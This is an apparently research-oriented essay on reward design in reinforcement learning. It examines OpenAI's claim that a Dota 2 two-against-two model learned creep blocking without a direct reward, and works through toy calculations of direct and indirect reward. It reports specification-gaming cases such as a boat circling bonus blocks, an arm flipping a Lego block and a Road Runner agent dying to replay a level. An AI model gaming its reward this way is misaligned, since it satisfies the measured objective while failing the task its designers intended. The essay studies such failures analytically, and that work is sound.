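# Specification gaming and emergent behaviour in reinforcement learning: can an agent discover a behaviour that is only indirectly rewarded?

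## What does it mean for an agent to find a tactic nobody rewarded?

OpenAI (2018) reported that a program it was training to play the video game Dota 2 had learned, "without any special guidance or reward", to "creep block", which means slowing its own side's soldiers by walking in front of them. OpenAI had written a reward specifically for creep blocking for an earlier Dota 2 program.

Both programs came out of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error rather than by being shown the correct moves. After each step, a rule written by the designers returns a number, called the reward, and training makes behaviour that leads to a higher total more likely. The designers choose what to reward, but not how the program earns it. Training sometimes produces a tactic that nobody programmed or rewarded, which researchers call emergent behaviour.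 The program may also earn the reward without doing the job the designers intended, which is called specification gaming or reward hacking.

### A game with a key and a chest

Suppose a player starts in the middle of a corridor of three squares, with a key on the left square and a locked chest on the right. Stepping onto the left square picks up the key but earns no points. Stepping onto the right square ends the game. A player with the key opens the chest and gets 10 points, while a player without it gets 1 point for a coin on the lid. A player who walks into the left wall stays in place.

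OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the key concepts of the field, defines the terms used here. The player is the agent, and the corridor is its environment. A state is a complete description of the situation, in this case the player's square and whether the player has the key. The actions are left and right. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick actions, and it usually gives each action a probability instead of selecting a single one. In large systems, a neural network computes these probabilities, and training adjusts the network. The reward is the number the agent receives after each step, and the reward function is the rule that produces it.

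What training tries to raise is the return, the sum of the rewards over the whole game. Most methods discount this sum, so that a reward counts for less the later it arrives. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by it once more:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

Set γ to 0.9. A player that steps right at once has a return of 1. A player that goes left for the key and then right twice receives 0, 0 and 10, so its return is

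G = 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

The detour is far better, although two of its three steps earn no reward. With γ at 0.3, however, the 10 points in the chest shrink to 0.09 × 10 = 0.9, which is less than the coin is worth, so training would favour the coin. The discount factor therefore limits how distant a consequence can be and still affect what the agent learns. It is easier to grasp as a half-life, the delay after which a reward has lost half its weight, which is about six and a half steps for γ = 0.9. During one Dota 2 training run, OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997. At seven and a half decisions per second, this lengthened the half-life from 46 seconds to five minutes.

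The value function gives the return an agent can expect from each state if it follows a particular policy. For a player that always fetches the key, the starting state is worth 8.1. Standing on the left square with the key is worth 9, and standing in the middle with the key is worth 10. The same states are worth less under a worse policy. If the player tosses a coin to choose each move, the starting state is worth only about 3.4.

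That coin-tossing player behaves much like an agent before training, and its expected returns show how training improves it. If it first moves left, its expected return rises from 3.4 to about 5.8, because it now has the key and will eventually reach the chest by chance. If it first moves right, it gets exactly 1. An action's advantage is the expected return after taking it minus the state's average return, so left has an advantage of +2.4 and right has one of −2.4. Proximal Policy Optimization, the algorithm OpenAI used for Dota 2, makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. On average, then, even the earliest updates make the player more likely to go for the key, although the reward function has no term for it.

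None of this happens unless the agent sometimes opens the chest. Exploration means trying actions whose results the agent has not yet learned. A player that stepped right in its first game, and then only repeated actions that had been rewarded, would collect the coin in every game. In the corridor, choosing at random is enough to prevent this, because a player that does so reaches the chest in half of its games. Exploration is much harder in Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's full account of the project, reports that between 8,000 and 80,000 actions are available at an average step, depending on the character, and that a game lasts about 20,000 steps.

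Long games also make it harder to work out which of the agent's many earlier actions led to a reward, a problem called credit assignment. The reward comes when the chest opens on the third step, but it depends on the first step. The value function helps because, once the agent has a good estimate of what having the key is worth, picking up the key immediately raises the estimated value. Training can then strengthen that action without waiting for the chest to open.

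### Sparse rewards, shaped rewards and self-play

A sparse reward depends only on the final outcome, such as winning or losing. It matches what designers want very closely, but it gives the agent little feedback. A shaped reward adds points for events along the way. In the corridor, a designer could add 2 points for picking up the key. The player would learn faster, and fetching the key would earn a reward in itself.

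Berner and colleagues used a shaped reward for Dota 2 to make credit assignment easier. The agent received reward for winning and for things that human players generally agree are good, such as gaining resources and killing enemies. They designed this reward at the start of the project, based on team members' familiarity with the game, and changed little afterwards.

OpenAI also trained agents without the extra rewards. In the one-against-one version of the game, an agent rewarded only for the result learned about ten times more slowly. It reached a skill rating of 70, the level of semi-professional players, while the best agent with a shaped reward reached 90. Berner and colleagues later ran a similar small experiment on the five-against-five game. The agent rewarded only for the result comfortably beat a program with hand-written rules, but it needed much more practice than one with the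 shaped reward. Judging from its games, they thought it played less well at the beginning of a match, the part furthest from the only reward. So an agent can learn a great deal of a complicated game from a reward given only at the end, though slowly and perhaps unevenly.

OpenAI trained its agents through self-play, in which an agent plays against current or past copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. The agents played 80% of their games against the current version and 20% against older ones, to keep their play from collapsing into a single strategy. The networks began with random parameters and did not learn from recordings of human games. At first the characters wandered aimlessly around the map. After several hours of training they gathered resources in recognisable ways, and after several days they used basic human strategies. Self-play changes which tactics earn reward,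 even when the reward function stays the same. A manoeuvre that is useless against an aimless opponent may start to earn reward once the opponent is competent.

### Was it wanted, and was it paid for?

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective" without achieving the outcome its designers intended. In one example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent raised that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it.

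*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, gives a more formal definition. It separates the true reward, which captures what the designers care about, from the proxy reward, which the agent trains on. Reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. This definition compares only the two expected returns, so it applies whether or not the proxy has a term for the behaviour that raised one and lowered the other.

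Emergent behaviour here means behaviour that training produced although the designers did not program it and no term in the reward function directly rewarded it. Whether the designers wanted the behaviour is a separate question, so a single tactic can be both emergent and an example of specification gaming.

| | A reward term paid for the behaviour itself | No reward term paid for the behaviour itself |
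|---|---|---|
| **The designers wanted it** | A Dota 2 agent blocks creeps and receives a "creep block" reward | Agents playing hide-and-seek build shelters out of boxes |
| **The designers did not want it** | A racing boat goes in circles, hitting the same green blocks | An agent playing Road Runner gets itself killed so that it can repeat a level |

The hide-and-seek agents come from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). Their reward gave them no direct incentive to touch any object, yet the hiders learned to push boxes together and lock them in place as a shelter. The boat, another case that Krakovna and colleagues describe, was directly rewarded for what it did. Its designers wanted it to finish a race quickly and added a shaped reward for hitting green blocks along the track, so the agent circled the same few blocks to collect that reward.

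The video game Road Runner gives an example of a tactic that is both emergent and specification gaming, the combination that is easiest to overlook. Several research groups have trained agents on the game's score and seen them die near the end of the first level. Dying scores no points, but it sends the agent back through the level, where it can collect the points again. The tactic is emergent because no term of the reward measures it, and it is specification gaming because the designers wanted an agent that got through the game.

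The table makes the line between its two rows look firmer than it is. Krakovna and colleagues accept that a loophole can count as a success for researchers who are only testing how well an algorithm maximises a given score. They place surprising solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped Lego block at one end and Move 37 at the other. The Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, and the move astonished human experts and proved pivotal in that game. Krakovna and colleagues know of no objective way to tell the good surprises from the bad ones. The line between the columns depends on what the reward function measures and how the game turns actions into later rewards, not on anyone's purposes, so placing creep blocking in the table takes some knowledge of Dota 2.

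### The parts of Dota 2 that matter here

Two teams of five players start from bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying the ancient, a large building in the enemy base. OpenAI also trained agents on smaller versions of the game, with one or two heroes on each side.

Three paths, called lanes, connect the bases. Towers along the lanes fire at enemies within range. Groups of weak computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, leave both bases at regular intervals, march down the lanes and attack any enemy units or buildings they meet. Players cannot give them orders.

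Heroes grow stronger during a match by earning gold, which buys items, and experience, which raises their level and unlocks or improves their abilities. Early in the game, both come largely from enemy creeps. Heroes gain experience if they are near an enemy creep when it dies, but only the hero who strikes the final blow gets the gold for killing it. Players call this a last hit, and it takes good timing because the creeps are also hitting each other. A hero can also kill a creep on its own side when it is nearly dead. This is called a deny, and it deprives the opponent of the last hit and part of the experience.

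Much therefore depends on where in the lane the creeps fight. If nobody interferes, the two opposing groups always meet at about the same point. The gaming site Sportskeeda explains how a player can move that point. Creeps cannot walk through a hero, so a hero can delay the leading creep by standing directly in front of it and moving back into its way whenever it tries to get past. Done well, this slows the whole group considerably, and the fight takes place nearer the player's own tower, where going for last hits is much safer.

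A player can block too much. If the two groups of creeps meet within range of the player's tower, the tower shoots the enemy creeps, the player's own creeps outlast them and march on, and the fighting ends up close to the enemy's tower instead. Blocking takes place before the groups meet, and it earns no gold or experience while it is going on. Any benefit comes in the last hits, denies and deaths of the fight that follows.

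## What did OpenAI report about creep blocking in Dota 2?

OpenAI wrote briefly about creep blocking in August 2017 and June 2018, each time about a different program. The first program played one against one and used a component that OpenAI had trained separately to block. The second played two against two and, according to OpenAI, learned to block during an ordinary training run. An interview with the team adds some detail about the first program, but the account of the second is based on only two sentences.

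### The one-against-one bot

On August 11, 2017, OpenAI's bot beat Dendi, a former world champion, 2–0 at The International, Dota 2's biggest annual tournament. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), published five days later, most of the bot's skill came from self-play, with incentives for winning and for simple measures such as health and last hits. But OpenAI trained the creep block separately, "as it happens before the opponent appears".

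Blocking at that stage is a task for one player, and OpenAI could work on it separately from the fighting that follows. The team updated its separate "creep block model" during the week of the tournament, after the bot had played the professional Arteezy. The update raised the bot's TrueSkill rating by one point.

TrueSkill is a rating system, similar to chess's Elo ratings, that estimates skill from who beats whom. OpenAI calculated the ratings from games between versions of the bot. For the later five-against-five project, Berner and colleagues gave an agent that acts at random a rating of 0, and reported that a lead of about 8.3 points corresponds to winning 80% of games. On that scale, a one-point lead corresponds to winning about 54% of games. OpenAI did not state whether the 2017 ratings used the same scale, so these percentages are only a rough guide to them.

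The one-point gain is small, but it only compares a newer creep block with an older one. OpenAI did not publish the more useful comparison between a bot that blocks and one that does not.

Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief technology officer at the time, gave a fuller account that November in Y Combinator's podcast interview *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017). He had spent about a month on behavioural cloning, which means training a network to predict expert players' actions from recordings of their games. At first, the bot copied the players' zigzag blocking movements even when there were no creeps nearby. Once it could block fairly reliably, Brockman passed it to a colleague, who improved it with reinforcement learning. Brockman called the result "the best creep block that anyone has seen".

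This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public descriptions of the bot. *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* (Irpan, 2017) quotes the original announcement, in which OpenAI said that the bot learned "from scratch by self-play" and did not use imitation learning. In June 2018 OpenAI again wrote that the 1v1 bot had started with random parameters and had not used human replays. Perhaps these statements described the main network and left out the component that handled the opening. Brockman's account deserves more weight on this point because it is more specific and he did the work in question.

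If Brockman was right, the 2017 bot's creep blocking started from human examples and also had its own reward, so the contrast with the later model is greater than OpenAI's 2018 post suggests. It would also mean that OpenAI could summarise a system's training and leave out a part that is very important to this question. Something the 2018 post doesn't mention may therefore still have been part of the training.

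The one-against-one bot learned to bait opponents, a tactic that the team had not rewarded, but this was separate from blocking. Two days before the match with Dendi, the team noticed that the newest version was taking needless damage during the first wave of creeps. A semi-professional tester declared it broken and went in for what looked like an easy kill, but he lost five games this way before he found an answer. The bot was drawing opponents into attacking and then fighting back at full strength. Szymon Sidor, a researcher on the team, told Y Combinator that this baiting was a major example of something the bot had learned without an explicit incentive. The baiting disappeared with further self-play because the bot also learned to counter it. Self-play could produce baiting, which needs an opponent to fall for it, but OpenAI had removed the opening block from the part of the game that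 self-play covered.

### The two-against-two model

OpenAI's post of June 25, 2018 mainly announced OpenAI Five, its system for the five-against-five game. Creep blocking appeared near the end, in a short list of surprising findings, under the heading "Creep blocking can be learned from scratch". There OpenAI disclosed that it had trained its one-against-one bot with a "creep block" reward, which neither the August 2017 post nor Brockman's interview had mentioned. It also reported that a team member had left a two-against-two model training while he was on holiday, to see how much a longer run would improve its play. To his surprise, the model learned to block creeps without any reward or guidance for doing so.

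Nobody had set up this run to study blocking. That makes it less likely that anyone had adjusted the training to encourage the behaviour, but it also means that nobody had planned how to measure it. OpenAI left out most of what an outsider would need to assess the finding:

- OpenAI did not give the reward weights. The post does not list what the model received reward for, or how much. OpenAI described the reward for OpenAI Five as mostly net worth, kills, deaths, assists and last hits, without stating whether the two-against-two model had the same one.
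- The length of the run is unknown. The only clue is that it continued through a holiday. Brockman had said in 2017 that the team's experiments typically lasted up to two weeks, but that was before the two-against-two model.
- OpenAI did not specify the starting parameters. It wrote that OpenAI Five and the one-against-one bot both began with random ones, and the words "from scratch" suggest the same for the two-against-two model. The post does not confirm it.
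- There is no mention of a repeat. When Berner and colleagues later trained four five-against-five agents with identical settings, the agents' ratings typically differed by about 2 points, so even overall skill varied somewhat from run to run. How much a particular habit such as blocking would vary is a separate matter, and one run cannot settle it.
- OpenAI published no measurement of the blocking itself: how often the model did it, how long it delayed the creeps, whether one hero or both took part, or whether it won more games as a result.

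OpenAI disclosed on the same list that a bug in its agents' code had given them a large negative reward for reaching level 25. The agents beat good amateur players anyway. The reward a program gives can evidently differ from the one its designers intended, and nobody may notice for some time, so the missing reward weights matter more. There is no sign of a bug that rewarded blocking, but only the code and its settings could rule one out.

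OpenAI's account still makes it plausible that one model blocked creeps after a run with no reward term for blocking. It came from people who had worked on a blocking component the year before and knew what good blocking looked like and how much effort it had taken to get. They could probably recognise the behaviour, and they had no obvious reason to expect it from this model. The item's heading, "can be learned from scratch", is a broader claim about what training can do, and it depends on a starting point that OpenAI did not describe.

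Irpan's 2017 rule of thumb for demonstrations and papers is to assume that the developers have not yet proved something works if they have not mentioned or shown it. By that rule, OpenAI's post does not establish that the model blocked reliably or that a second run would have produced the same result.

### A different system from OpenAI Five

OpenAI's post attributes the creep blocking only to the two-against-two model, but because the post announced OpenAI Five, it is easy to credit the wrong system. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2*, published the same day, was an early example. In it, the reporter wrote that researchers had needed to teach the 2017 bot to creep block, while "the new bots" had learned it on their own. The rest of the article is about OpenAI Five, so most readers would have taken the new bots to be the five-against-five team.

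The article then quotes Brooke Chan, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying that the system "came up with its own strategies through self-play". Chan's example was a different strategy, in which the system gave up some of its own vulnerable territory to take some of its opponent's. OpenAI had described the same strategy in its post, where it said that OpenAI Five repeatedly abandoned the lane safest for its own side to control the lane safest for the enemy. The quotation supports the general idea that self-play can produce strategies, but it is not a second report of creep blocking.

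The system that beat the world champions in April 2019 came from an even later run, which Berner and colleagues say began on June 30, 2018, five days after OpenAI published the story about the holiday. Their reward table for that run has no term for creep blocking, but it does not show whether earlier runs had one. They also do not report whether the champion system blocked creeps.

Berner and colleagues don't mention creep blocking or the two-against-two model in the paper or its appendices. The omission is a little surprising, since the appendices describe several other oddities from the project. In a fresh training run, for example, agents got worse when they began to use Divine Rapier, an item that drops to the ground when its owner dies and that either team can then pick up. The team also found that replacing a set of 128 learned parameters with zeros inexplicably improved the agent.

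In the appendices, Berner and colleagues note that a few of the system's inputs were left over from an early version of OpenAI Five that had played a restricted one-against-one game. OpenAI therefore carried parts of the design over from smaller versions of the game to larger ones. This does not show that the two-against-two model inherited any trained parameters, because an input is only information about the game, not a habit of play. Models from the same project can share parts of their design without sharing what they learned, so it would help to know exactly where the two-against-two run began.

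Team members also took questions from players in public in April 2019, after the win over the champions. The most prominent exchanges cover topics such as item choices, where to place wards (items that reveal part of the map) and the cost of training, but not creep blocking.

### How readers took the claim in 2018

Most of the technical discussion in June 2018 was about scale, and nobody mentioned creep blocking in a thread on a reinforcement-learning forum where the writer gwern posted a summary of OpenAI's work. The summary emphasised how simple the method was. It combined a standard algorithm with basic reward shaping and a few crude ways of encouraging exploration, and used an enormous amount of computation to compensate for its simplicity.

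They did argue about the related question of how much of the agents' success came from the shaped reward. gwern thought that shaping might not be particularly necessary, citing OpenAI's win-or-lose experiment with the one-against-one agent. Another commenter suspected that the system worked mainly because of shaping, and that learning would become intractable without it. The two-against-two model could have been useful evidence, but neither commenter asked which rewards it had received, and OpenAI's post does not make this clear. Its blocking would strongly support gwern's view if it had received only a win-or-lose reward, whereas additional rewards for gold and experience might have given it a much shorter route to blocking.

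Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Irpan wrote that the post had "enough details to satisfy me". Irpan was most surprised that a standard algorithm could cope with such long games. Irpan had previously thought that progress in AI depended about equally on hardware and software, and now leaned towards 60% hardware. The teamwork between the five heroes surprised Irpan less, because each agent received so much information about its teammates that it could usually work out what they had just done. Irpan did not comment on the two-against-two model.

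## When is a behaviour rewarded directly, and when only indirectly?

OpenAI's phrase "without any special guidance or reward" rules out a reward for blocking itself, but not rewards for things that blocking helps a player collect, such as gold. Distinguishing the two requires a definition of direct and indirect reward that is precise enough to use in calculations.

### A working definition

Designers often write a reward as a weighted sum of measured events. After each step the agent receives

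r = w₁·m₁ + w₂·m₂ + … + wₙ·mₙ

where each m measures something about the step, such as gold gained or health lost, and each w sets how much that measurement counts. A negative weight turns a term into a penalty.

A behaviour is directly rewarded if at least one reward term gives more reward when the agent does it, even with all its later consequences held fixed. It is only indirectly rewarded if no term does that and its whole advantage over the alternatives comes from terms that depend on its later consequences. In the corridor game, fetching the key is only indirectly rewarded. The version that gives 2 extra points for picking up the key rewards it both directly and indirectly.

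This is a working definition, and the idea of holding consequences fixed comes from the study of cause and effect. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates it with a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also raises the risk of clots, so the pill's total effect combines a possible increase in risk with a decrease from preventing pregnancies. Its direct effect is the change in risk when pregnancy is held fixed. In creep blocking, the place where the creeps fight corresponds to pregnancy, and the reward corresponds to the clots.

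Whether a behaviour earns reward when its consequences are held fixed can depend on the level at which they are held. Pearl describes a drug that works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug. If the aspirin dose is fixed at zero, the drug does nothing, but it works if the aspirin dose is fixed higher. Similarly, a designer could give a bonus for blocking only when the fight ends up near the hero's own tower. Blocking would then earn the bonus with the fight fixed near the tower, but not with it fixed in the middle of the lane. The bonus is clearly a reward for blocking, so a reward is direct if a term rewards the behaviour at even one level of the consequences.

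Whether a behaviour is rewarded directly also depends on how we describe it, so we have to choose a description before applying the definition. For example, a bonus for creeps that arrive late rewards blocking directly if blocking means slowing the creeps down, but only indirectly if it means standing in front of the leading creep, because the delay is then a consequence of blocking.

### A toy version of creep blocking

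Suppose a hero can either block or simply walk down the lane. Blocking costs 0.1 immediately. Three steps later, the hero collects gold worth 3 if it blocked and 2 if it walked. No term measures blocking. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward three steps away keeps 0.9³ = 0.729 of its value, so the returns are

blocking: −0.1 + 0.729 × 3 = 2.087

walking: 0.729 × 2 = 1.458

Blocking is better by 0.629, which combines a direct and an indirect effect. If the gold stays at 2, blocking changes the return only by its penalty, so its direct effect is −0.1. The indirect effect is 0.729, the amount the return rises if the hero walks but receives the gold that blocking would have brought. Pearl defines indirect effects in the same way, by withholding a treatment while supplying the consequences it would have had. The two effects add up to the total here because the reward is a simple sum, but they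 may not when causes interact.

With a discount factor of 0.4, a reward three steps away keeps only 0.064 of its value. Blocking is then worth 0.092 and walking 0.128, so training would favour walking. The preference switches at a discount factor of about 0.46, where the extra gold is worth as much as the 0.1 penalty for blocking. The reward terms are the same throughout, so a published list of them is not enough to show whether training would favour an indirectly rewarded behaviour. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, treat a missing discount factor, time-step length or description of the reward as a warning sign in a research paper.

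### Removing the payoff

The toy case suggests a test in which we cut the link between blocking and gold, so that the hero collects 2 whatever it does, and see whether blocking fades as training continues. Without a direct bonus, blocking should fade, because it now has a downside and no benefit. A direct bonus of 0.2 for blocking would keep it going.

| Discount factor of 0.9 | Return from blocking | Return from walking |
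|---|---|---|
| Blocking raises gold from 2 to 3 | 2.087 | 1.458 |
| Gold is 2 either way | 1.358 | 1.458 |
| Gold is 2 either way, with a bonus of 0.2 for blocking | 1.558 | 1.458 |

The closest published idea to this test is a definition of intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make the other action just as good. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would stop watering them, so she intends the growth. In the toy case, applying this definition means giving the hero 3 gold either way instead of 2. Walking is then worth 2.187 and blocking 2.087. The gap of 0.1 in favour of walking is the same as when the hero gets 2 gold either way, because in both cases the gold doesn't depend on the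 choice.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses diagrams in which arrows show what influences what. Roughly, an agent has what the paper calls an instrumental control incentive if it could change its reward by using its decision to influence some variable. Such an incentive can exist only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that variable, to the reward. In the toy case, the path runs from the choice to block, through the position of the fight, to the gold.

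Everitt and colleagues define incentives for variables, whereas the working definition here classifies behaviours. An agent can therefore have an incentive to change a variable even when a particular way of changing it isn't worthwhile. With a discount factor of 0.4, the hero would still gain from having the fight nearer its tower, so it still has an incentive to move the fight, but it would lose more than it gained by blocking. We can't tell this from the arrows alone, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't help to compare the strength of different incentives.

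Researchers have also used the cut in training to stop agents from learning unwanted tactics. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it. Pushing the person into the river earns 0 but opens the short way, so an ordinary agent pushes and then collects the 10. The researchers then calculated the reward as though the person always stayed on the path, whatever the agent did. Under that reward, the agent does best by taking the long way, so it no longer pushes.

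The test is harder to interpret in real games, which are more complicated than either toy example, because a behaviour may be rewarded in several ways. Suppose blocking also brings experience worth 0.5 at the same time as the gold. If the experimenter cuts only the link to gold, blocking is still worth more than the alternative, about 1.72 against 1.46, although no term rewards it directly. A behaviour that persists after one link is cut may therefore still be rewarded through another. Ward and colleagues address this by looking for the smallest set of outcomes that, if all were guaranteed, would make another action just as good. They acknowledge that checking every possible set is infeasible in practice.

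A behaviour can also depend on having both direct and indirect rewards. With a discount factor of 0.4, a bonus of 0.05 for blocking and the link to gold intact, blocking has a return of 0.142 and walking has 0.128. The return from blocking drops to 0.092 without the bonus and to 0.078 without the link, so the hero walks if either is removed. In a similar case from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to reduce her taxes, but she would keep her money if she received only one of those benefits. If blocking faded after the link to gold was cut, that would therefore not show that the bonus had played no part.

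The test has one advantage over reading the list of terms, because rewards that cancel out don't change its result. With a discount factor of 0.9, a designer could add a bonus of 0.18 for blocking and a penalty of 0.2 on the next step. Their discounted sum is zero, so blocking is worth exactly what it was before. The bonus makes blocking directly rewarded under the working definition, but once the link to gold is cut, blocking still loses by 0.1. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) catalogues ways of rewriting a reward without changing the best policy. These include potential-based shaping, which *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) also analyses.

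### From the act to the final result

Real reward functions differ in how directly they reward the behaviour of interest. The most direct terms measure the act itself, as OpenAI's "creep block" reward for its one-against-one bot apparently did. Knox and colleagues found several such terms in research on self-driving cars, including rewards for steering straight at all times and for not changing lanes. Robot designers still use them. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025), which trains robots to copy movements, has a term for how long each foot is in the air, to encourage humanoid robots to step instead of shuffling.

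A slightly less direct reward depends on a result that follows the behaviour almost at once. *FT-WBC* (2026) trains a legged robot to move at the velocity its operators command. One of its main reward terms is largest when the robot's velocity exactly matches the command, and shrinks towards zero as the error grows. The robot has to move its legs to match the command, so this term rewards stepping almost immediately without measuring it. The same reward function also has terms that reward stepping more directly, for lifting the feet clear of the ground and for not letting them slip, although none of these enforces a fixed pattern of steps.

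Rewards for a resource that arrives later, such as gold in Dota 2, are less direct. A sparse reward for the final result alone is the least direct. Discounting and credit assignment become bigger obstacles as rewards become less direct. A designer can get a particular act more quickly by adding a reward term for it, but the agent then has a reason to perform the act even where it does no good.

Knox and colleagues advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", and trace this advice to two standard textbooks. Most of the researchers they surveyed had not followed it. They judged that 13 of 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving clearly rewarded some way of achieving good driving. They admit that this judgement is partly subjective, because designers do not always say what they ultimately want. Keeping to the middle of the lane, for example, could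 be a goal in itself or a habit that usually prevents accidents.

### Rewards that favour a behaviour without naming it

"No reward for blocking" means that no reward term measures blocking. It doesn't mean that no reward favours blocking, which is a much stronger claim because it also covers everything that blocking leads to. The stronger claim is false in the toy case with a discount factor of 0.9, where the gold term makes blocking the better choice without measuring it. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, leaving something out of a reward function does not remove an agent's incentive to influence it.

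A simple reward can strongly favour behaviours it does not measure directly. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess and colleagues (2017) rewarded simulated walkers mainly for forward velocity, with small additions such as a penalty for using too much force at the joints. They trained the walkers on courses with hurdles, gaps and low platforms. A two-legged walker learned to jump over hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms, although no term in the reward measured jumping or crouching. These skills appeared reliably when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds.

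Heess and colleagues brought out particular skills by changing the terrain while keeping each body's reward the same. Hurdles gave the walker an incentive to jump, since a walker stuck behind one has no forward velocity. On flat ground, the same reward would provide no comparable incentive. Which behaviours a reward favours therefore depends on the environment as well as the reward function, so nobody can work it out from the reward terms alone.

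Designers can use indirect rewards on purpose. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained four-legged robots to use as little mechanical energy as possible, and found that this played a key part in producing natural gaits at different speeds. On even ground, the gaits resembled those of horses and sheep. In *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024) rewarded low energy use relative to the distance travelled. Their robot walked at low speeds and trotted at higher ones, although the reward had no term for a particular gait.

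No term in that reward measures trotting, so under the working definition it is only indirectly rewarded. But designers can have a good idea of what behaviour to expect without writing a reward for it. Liang and colleagues drew on the example of animals, which change gait to save energy, and they offer guidance on choosing the weight of the energy term.

### By-products and old habits

An agent can also do something that earns it nothing, directly or indirectly. In another example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob gains nothing from the loss of the car, which is only a by-product of burning the garage. Everitt and colleagues also exclude such cases from their definition of an instrumental control incentive. Even if every optimal policy affects a variable, there is no such incentive unless that variable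 can influence the reward.

An agent may appear to be creep blocking when it is only walking down the middle of the lane to reach the fight and delaying its own creeps by accident. Cutting the link between the creeps' position and the gold would not stop this behaviour, because the agent was never slowing the creeps for the gold. A behaviour that survives this cut may therefore be a by-product with no reward of its own.

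Sometimes only part of an effect is a by-product. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a system that recommends articles to users, who become more interested in the topics it shows them. An ordinary system can earn more clicks by making its users' tastes more predictable. When the researchers removed that incentive, tastes still changed, but less, and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. Even a system that recommended articles at random changed tastes a little, so the remaining change came from showing people articles at all.

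A behaviour may also be a habit carried over from earlier training. Ward and colleagues discuss agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin while avoiding obstacles. In the standard training levels the coin is always at the far right, so running right is a good way to get it. When researchers put the coin in front of a trained agent, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that the agent did not intend to get the coin. Agents trained with the coin in many places did change their behaviour when it appeared in front of them.

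The cut-link test can therefore mislead if the agent is no longer learning. Running right had led to the coin throughout training, and the agent kept doing it when it was no longer necessary. The test is meant to show what training makes worthwhile, so the agent has to keep training after the change or start again from random parameters. Continued training may take a while to remove a habit. Suppose a hero learns to block for a bonus of 0.2 and then moves to a game with no bonus and no link to gold. It now loses 0.1 every time it blocks, but it can discover this only if it sometimes walks instead. Starting again from random parameters rules out such habits.

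## How could rewards for gold, experience and winning teach an agent to block creeps?

Blocking itself earns no gold or experience, so ordinary rewards can teach it only if it improves the fight that follows. Dota 2 players have long believed that it does, and they explain how in their guides. OpenAI later published enough about its training to allow a rough estimate of how much extra reward an agent gets from a better fight, and of whether training could link that reward to the block.

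### From a slower wave to a better fight

A hero that slows its own creeps gives the enemy's creeps time to walk further, so the two groups meet nearer the hero's tower. *How to Win the Mid Lane in Dota 2* (Radu M., 2024) explains why a hero wants to fight there. The first tower in a lane heals heroes on its own side and increases their armour, so a hero that fights an opponent standing beside the enemy tower gradually falls behind. A hero near its own tower can also retreat to it if several opponents ambush it, and early in the game the tower does enough damage to discourage them from following.

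Blocking also gives the hero a terrain advantage. In the middle lane, a good block brings the fight onto the hero's own uphill side, where ranged opponents attacking from below miss 25% of the time, according to a guide on the gaming site DOTAFire. Dotabuff's *What is High Ground Advantage* (2020) adds that heroes on low ground cannot see enemies above them, while heroes on high ground can see those below. A hero that has blocked well should therefore lose less health while going for the same last hits.

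To collect gold, the opponent has to move away from its own tower, which makes it easier to kill, as Sportskeeda points out. If it stays back, it misses last hits, and if it stays far enough back, it misses the experience as well. The hero also gets more chances to deny creeps. Sando (2014), in *Managing Your Lane Effectively*, reports that a deny reduced the experience opponents received from a melee (close-range) creep from 62 to 36.

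Blocking can even help by weakening the hero's own creeps. At the time of Sando's guide, each group had three melee creeps and one ranged creep. The ranged creep did more than a third of the group's damage but had little health. If a hero holds up the melee creeps, the ranged one may get ahead and be killed first. The hero's group then loses ground, and the fighting moves closer to the hero's tower. Sando considers the match's first block especially important because it sets the lane's starting point for the rest of the game. If so, one short block could affect the gold from many later creeps.

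None of these writers measured how many last hits a block is worth. They were advising human players, and the game changed a good deal between 2014 and 2024. But they largely agree on the sequence, which depends on game rules that apply equally to people and artificial agents.

### What the better fight was worth

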